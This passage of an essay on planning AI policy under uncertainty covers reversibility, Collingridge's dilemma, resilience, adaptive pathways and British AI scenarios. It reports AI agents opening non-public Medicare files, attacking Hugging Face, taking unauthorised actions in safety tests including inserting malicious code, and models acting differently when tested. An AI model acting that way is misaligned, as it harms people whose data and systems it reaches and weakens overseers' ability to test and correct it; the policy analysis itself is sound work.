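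These changes can be reversed, but only slowly and expensively, and people can affect the expense. Gans (2024) argues that societies should look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible. A hospital could keep enough radiologists to read scans without AI, for example, although this would cost money every year. The numerical example suggests that such spending is most worthwhile when only use reveals the truth. Being able to reverse deployment then raises the value of the better choice from 2 to 6. If the truth will emerge anyway, it raises that value only from 5 to 6, because waiting was already a good alternative. Most of the harms to schools and jobs can be discovered only through use.

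## What adaptation needs, and plans that do not depend on forecasts

If people can discover most of AI's harm to schools and jobs only through use, a lot depends on how quickly they notice the harm and respond. Here the argument against planning rests on its last two premises, that adaptation needs no foresight and that people can correct their mistakes along the way.

To correct a mistake, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to its cause and act before the harm becomes permanent. Cochrane's example of air safety meets these conditions well. Nobody can overlook a crash, investigators can usually work out the cause from the wreckage and the flight recorders, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type within days.

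Correcting the mistake of leaded petrol took most of a century, and by then children had already grown up with the damage. American drivers began using it in 1923. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year, and sales stopped for a while, but a government committee found no good reason for a ban. The harm to everybody else was harder to see because small amounts of lead lower children's intelligence slightly without making them visibly ill, and children also took in lead from paint and water pipes. By the time researchers had separated the causes, car makers had designed their engines around leaded fuel. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

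Delay matters more when the harm is growing. A harm that doubles every six weeks is four times as large after twelve weeks, while one that doubles every week is 4,096 times as large. An agency that takes twelve weeks to respond to a problem could therefore cope well with one technology and badly with another.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, discussed leaded petrol as one of his cases in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

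This is only a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. Frisch and Peierls foresaw the danger of fallout before anyone had built an atomic bomb, and governments made cars much safer long after people had come to rely on them.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose faults appear quickly and cost little to fix, rather than rely on better forecasting. For example, he preferred several small power stations to a huge one that takes ten years to build. His advice resembles the economists' case for option value. It also weakens the premise that adaptation needs no foresight, because somebody has to make a technology easy to change before anyone knows what will be wrong with it.

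*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but one that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming entrenched, rather than rules.

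A government can address the shortage of evidence without knowing what the evidence will show. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the dilemma, then discusses public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and the reporting of harmful events. A government can require all of these. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder, which makes these measures more important. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until people are using the system.

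### How long correction took in 2026

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from government papers that became public on 23 November. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August. It emailed the government on 10 September, officials saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

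OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice and at least another 29 to tell the government. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives both July and mid-August as the date OpenAI found out. If July is right, OpenAI noticed sooner but took longer to tell the government. The company said that no one's medical records were involved and that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier. It also disclosed that its agents had reached non-public information in other Australian government services.

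An Australian inquiry questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its response had not been good enough and agreed that the breach might never have become known without its email. The government is considering whether to make reports of such breaches compulsory, and new AI safety laws may follow in 2027.

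People traced the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, much faster. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks.

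Supporters of adaptation can fairly say that both cases led to correction. The damage was limited, the company admitted its mistakes, and a government began to consider new rules. Critics can reply that the correction came after the harm in both cases and was slow in Australia. An 84-day delay is harmless if an agent has read some health statistics, but it could be disastrous if an agent has found a way to copy itself or has helped somebody make a pathogen.

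These cases probably make detection look better than it is, because we know only about incidents that somebody noticed. The technology also changes during the delay. At the pace METR has measured since 2024, the length of tasks that AI can do grows by more than 90 percent in 84 days, so by the time a government learns about a system's faults, its maker may already have a much more capable one.

Human oversight sometimes stops harm in time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. Oversight succeeded in that case, but it depended on one volunteer's judgement.

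### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say governments should put most of their effort into limiting the damage from accidents and attacks. They accept that nobody has well-founded probabilities for an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past cases to count and no precise model to calculate from. They argue that the effects of restricting AI are just as uncertain, and that a restriction might even increase the danger. They therefore want policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong.

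Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience. It includes early-warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and support for a free press. They call these "no regret" policies because they would be useful whether AI develops slowly or becomes superintelligent. They also favour competition and openly published models, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course.

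They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The methods for building it are widely known and the costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. If only a few models were available, one flaw could affect everyone who relied on them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. It also points out that people defended themselves against the first computer worms with better software and rewards for finding faults, and that governments did not restrict access to computers.

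This argument is strongest where an attacker still has to do something difficult after getting help from AI. Somebody who wants to make a pathogen has to obtain materials, and a company that screens DNA orders may catch them whether or not they used AI. The argument is weaker for a system that acts without a human attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would immediately shut down and redesign a system that behaved badly in a minor task, before trusting it with something important. The agent that opened the Medicare files was doing routine research. The damage was small, which fits their expectations, but the response was far from immediate, and weeks may have passed before the agent's maker noticed.

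Kapoor and Narayanan's case also relies on forecasts. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and open models to stay close behind private ones. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. A few months' delay may be worthwhile if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems.

Governments have done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of agencies and private bodies that would have to work together, and the many ways to block a decision in Washington. This is a problem for anyone who prefers adaptation because they think governments are incompetent, since adaptation also needs somebody to fund defences and run warning systems. Building resilience doesn't necessarily put a country at a disadvantage, however. RAND, the American research organisation, argues that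 a country that adopts advanced AI later but manages the risks better could end up ahead of one that adopts it first and suffers costly disruption.

Some economic protections work the same way. Nolan says people can already see the main dangers in outline, such as mass job losses and extreme concentration of wealth, and he would prepare with stronger unions, better unemployment benefits, public health care and higher taxes on the rich. He thinks nothing would be lost if AI turned out to be a disappointment, but that is true only for people who would support these policies anyway. Opponents would count the taxes as a cost however AI turned out, so some people could regret these policies even though they don't depend on a forecast.

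### Simple rules and a human fallback

To trace a harm to its cause, people need some understanding of that cause. In a paper for the annual meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2026, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier considers a future in which AI agents can predict how people will react, but people can't make sense of how the agents decide. He calls this "asymmetric understanding". When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators took one of its moves for a mistake and saw its value only later. Similarly, a central bank might realise too late that trading programs had manoeuvred it into rescuing them.

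Brunnermeier distinguishes asymmetric understanding from Knightian uncertainty. Under Knightian uncertainty, traders may have no idea how likely a rise in interest rates is, but they know what a rise would be. With asymmetric understanding, people might lack the concepts to describe what an agent was doing.

He recommends strict, simple rules for this situation. A detailed rule gives a cleverer opponent more to exploit, and regulators can fine-tune a rule well only if they understand the people or machines it applies to. He admits that simple rules are crude and will discourage good risks along with bad ones. He would also keep a separate market for slow, simple trades, so that human traders stay in practice and people can keep trading if the AI-dominated market fails.

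He thinks an off switch would not be enough by itself. If AI programs did most of the trading, turning them off could cause a panic, and without a fallback nobody would be able to take over. He is also sceptical of requiring a person to approve large trades, because somebody who can't understand a trade will approve it blindly. His best example of a fallback is cash, the only form of payment that still worked when the power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

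Somebody must complete all of this preparation before the failure, but they don't need to predict when it will happen or how AI will develop. People still have to judge whether a failure is likely enough to justify the cost of a separate market.

Brunnermeier presents the whole scenario as speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers. He wants to stop AI's understanding from getting too far ahead of society's, but he doesn't conclude that innovation has to slow down, because people could also learn faster. He has no measure of this gap yet and asks other researchers to develop one. Someone who doubts that people can learn much faster might accept his analysis and still support a slowdown.

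### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners in other fields have developed methods for when nobody trusts the forecasts. One is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts usually start with a forecast and look for the plan that suits it best, but in this method they start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail.

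Officials first agree on what would count as failure. Analysts then simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and identify the conditions that the failures share. The officials revise the plan to handle those conditions and test it again. When RAND researchers did this for a water agency in southern California, they found that its plan was most likely to fail if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced the water it could import, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for these conditions and decide in advance how to respond.

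In an invented example about AI and jobs, a government has $20 billion. It could retrain 1 million people from occupations it expects AI to replace, or insure incomes, which would support 2 million people who lost their jobs, whatever their occupation. It counts a policy as a failure if it reaches fewer than half of those who lose their jobs. The middle columns depend on how many of the lost jobs turn out to be in the occupations the government chose for retraining.

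| Jobs lost | Retraining, 20% in chosen occupations | Retraining, 50% in chosen occupations | Retraining, 80% in chosen occupations | Income insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 million | 20% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 million | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Retraining fails if the government picks the wrong occupations or if job losses are very large, while insurance fails only if more than 4 million people lose their jobs. Officials could count insurance claims and have a law ready to enlarge the fund, without guessing which occupations AI will replace. Much of Hayek's objection to a national retraining programme therefore doesn't apply to insurance, which doesn't depend on knowledge that only workers and employers have.

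Like equal weighting, the number of failures in such a table depends on which rows we include, so it is not a probability. It is safer to use the table only to find out why a policy fails. The result also depends on the standard officials choose. Insurance would do badly if the aim were to get people back to work, because it pays their bills but doesn't teach them a new trade.

Robust decision making needs a model that connects policies with their results. Engineers have good models for water supplies, but analysts working on AI would have to rely on judgement for many of the connections. A policy could then pass every test because the model left out whatever would have made it fail.

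### How London plans for a rising sea

In another method, adaptive pathways, planners arrange possible measures in a sequence and specify what would prompt each step. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's 2012 plan to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods. The planners didn't know how far the sea would rise. They worked with an estimate of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also considered an extreme case of 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme case at once could have wasted billions of pounds, while building for the lower estimate could have left more than a million people in danger.

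They therefore chose steps that kept later choices open. The first was to maintain and improve the existing defences, including the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that has protected London since 1982. Later steps included raising the river walls and then improving or replacing the Barrier, possibly with a new one further downstream. For the most extreme rise, the planners considered a permanent barrier with locks for ships. They also set aside land that later defences might need.

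The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, such as sea level, river flows and the condition of the walls, and reviews the whole plan about every ten years. After the first full review, in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It expects to decide by 2040 what should follow the Barrier.

The planners work backwards from the point at which a defence would no longer be good enough, because a replacement takes years to build. Suppose a barrier will be too low once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a new one takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during construction, so the government has to decide by the time the rise reaches 40 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, it has to decide by 20 centimetres. An adaptive plan therefore still uses a forecast, but only for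 the time the next step takes.

### Signposts for AI

A similar plan for AI would choose some measurements as signposts and link each to a step the government had already prepared. For example, the government could write rules for outside testing of AI models now and bring them into force when models reached a certain score. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, an article on Noah Smith's blog, interprets the industry's letter on pacing the frontier similarly. On that reading, the letter asks governments and companies to create the option of slowing progress towards fully automated AI research, whether or not they later use it.

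AI is advancing much faster than the sea is rising, so response time matters even more. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare new controls and wants them in place before AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or 160 hours. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 196 days, the government has to start when AI can do tasks of about 44 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the government has to start at about 9 hours. METR has measured both rates, over different periods, so a government that didn't know which would continue would have to start at about 9 hours or shorten its preparations. If it could prepare the controls in three months, it could wait until about 79 hours even at the faster rate.

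Preparation can replace some foresight. A government that has already drafted the law, trained the inspectors and agreed on the tests can respond quickly, so it doesn't need to forecast as far ahead. Some opponents of planning could accept this. McAfee, for example, also wants the ability to respond quickly.

### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials scenarios for testing their policies. The office first developed scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important and uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

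The office published the new version in June 2026. It uses six factors: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and who can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of mental tasks | Few people adopt it, and security measures contain most harm |
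| Open Frontier | The same | Access is wide, job losses are considerable, and harm is hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most mental tasks | The economy booms, and people find new work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks | Growth is strong, but job losses are widespread and AI that doesn't follow human aims poses severe risks |

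A department can ask how a policy would do in each of these scenarios. A retraining programme for a few chosen trades might work in Slow Burn, where AI displaces workers only in certain sectors, but it would probably be overwhelmed in Transformation Economy.

The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely each of its scenarios is. It says that the real future will contain elements of several, and that the scenarios don't cover everything that might happen. They leave out any response by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and compare the results.

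Leaving out the likelihoods is reasonable, but it limits what officials can do with the scenarios. Take-Off would require much more spending on security than Slow Burn, and a treasury with a limited budget can't prepare fully for both. Officials will have to decide how seriously to take each, and if they do so without discussing it, they may prepare for the future that looks most like the present.

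### How such plans fail

People may miss or misread the signposts. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, far more than in any earlier winter, but most of the closures were due to heavy rain in the river's catchment. Somebody who looked only at the number of closures could have mistaken a wet winter for a fast-rising sea. AI measurements have worse problems. METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, so a government waiting for AI to reach 44 hours, as in the example above, might not have known when it did. Testing can also change the result, because some AI models behave differently when they can tell that they are in a test.

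A plan can use several measurements so that it doesn't depend on any single one, and treat a failed measurement as a reason to act. If nobody can tell any longer how capable the best models are, the government could require more testing until somebody can. Opponents of this precaution would say that a company shouldn't suffer because researchers had run out of difficult tasks.

Governments may also see a signpost and ignore it. Countries that adopted the euro agreed to keep budget deficits below 3 percent of national income or face penalties. When France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers suspended the procedure against them in November 2003. Brunnermeier makes a similar point about banks. Central banks would like to promise not to rescue careless banks, but in a crisis they have little time and a great deal to lose, and they usually step in. A government that had promised to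 slow AI at a certain point could face similar pressure from companies, investors and rival countries.

One remedy is to make the prepared step happen unless somebody stops it. When people lose their jobs, unemployment insurance pays them without a new vote. A testing requirement could likewise take effect automatically when models reached a certain score, and a legislature that wanted to cancel it would have to do so openly. Automatic rules are harder to ignore, but they take effect even when the measurement is wrong.

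The hardest problem is that nobody can write a scenario about something that hasn't occurred to them, such as a new kind of accident or institution. Missing combinations of known factors are easier to fix. Scoring six factors from 1 to 5 allows 15,625 combinations, of which the British set contains five. None of the five combines very fast progress with strong international cooperation, the future that many supporters of a joint slowdown hope for, but officials could easily add one that does.

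Before Covid, Britain had planned mainly for an influenza pandemic, and a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that this was the wrong one to prepare for. The plans assumed that a new virus would spread whatever anyone did, so the country had no system ready for mass testing and contact tracing. Hospitals could still use its stock of masks and gowns, though it was too small, because such equipment helps against many diseases. Similarly, trained investigators, compulsory accident reports and reserve funds would be useful after an AI accident that no scenario had included.
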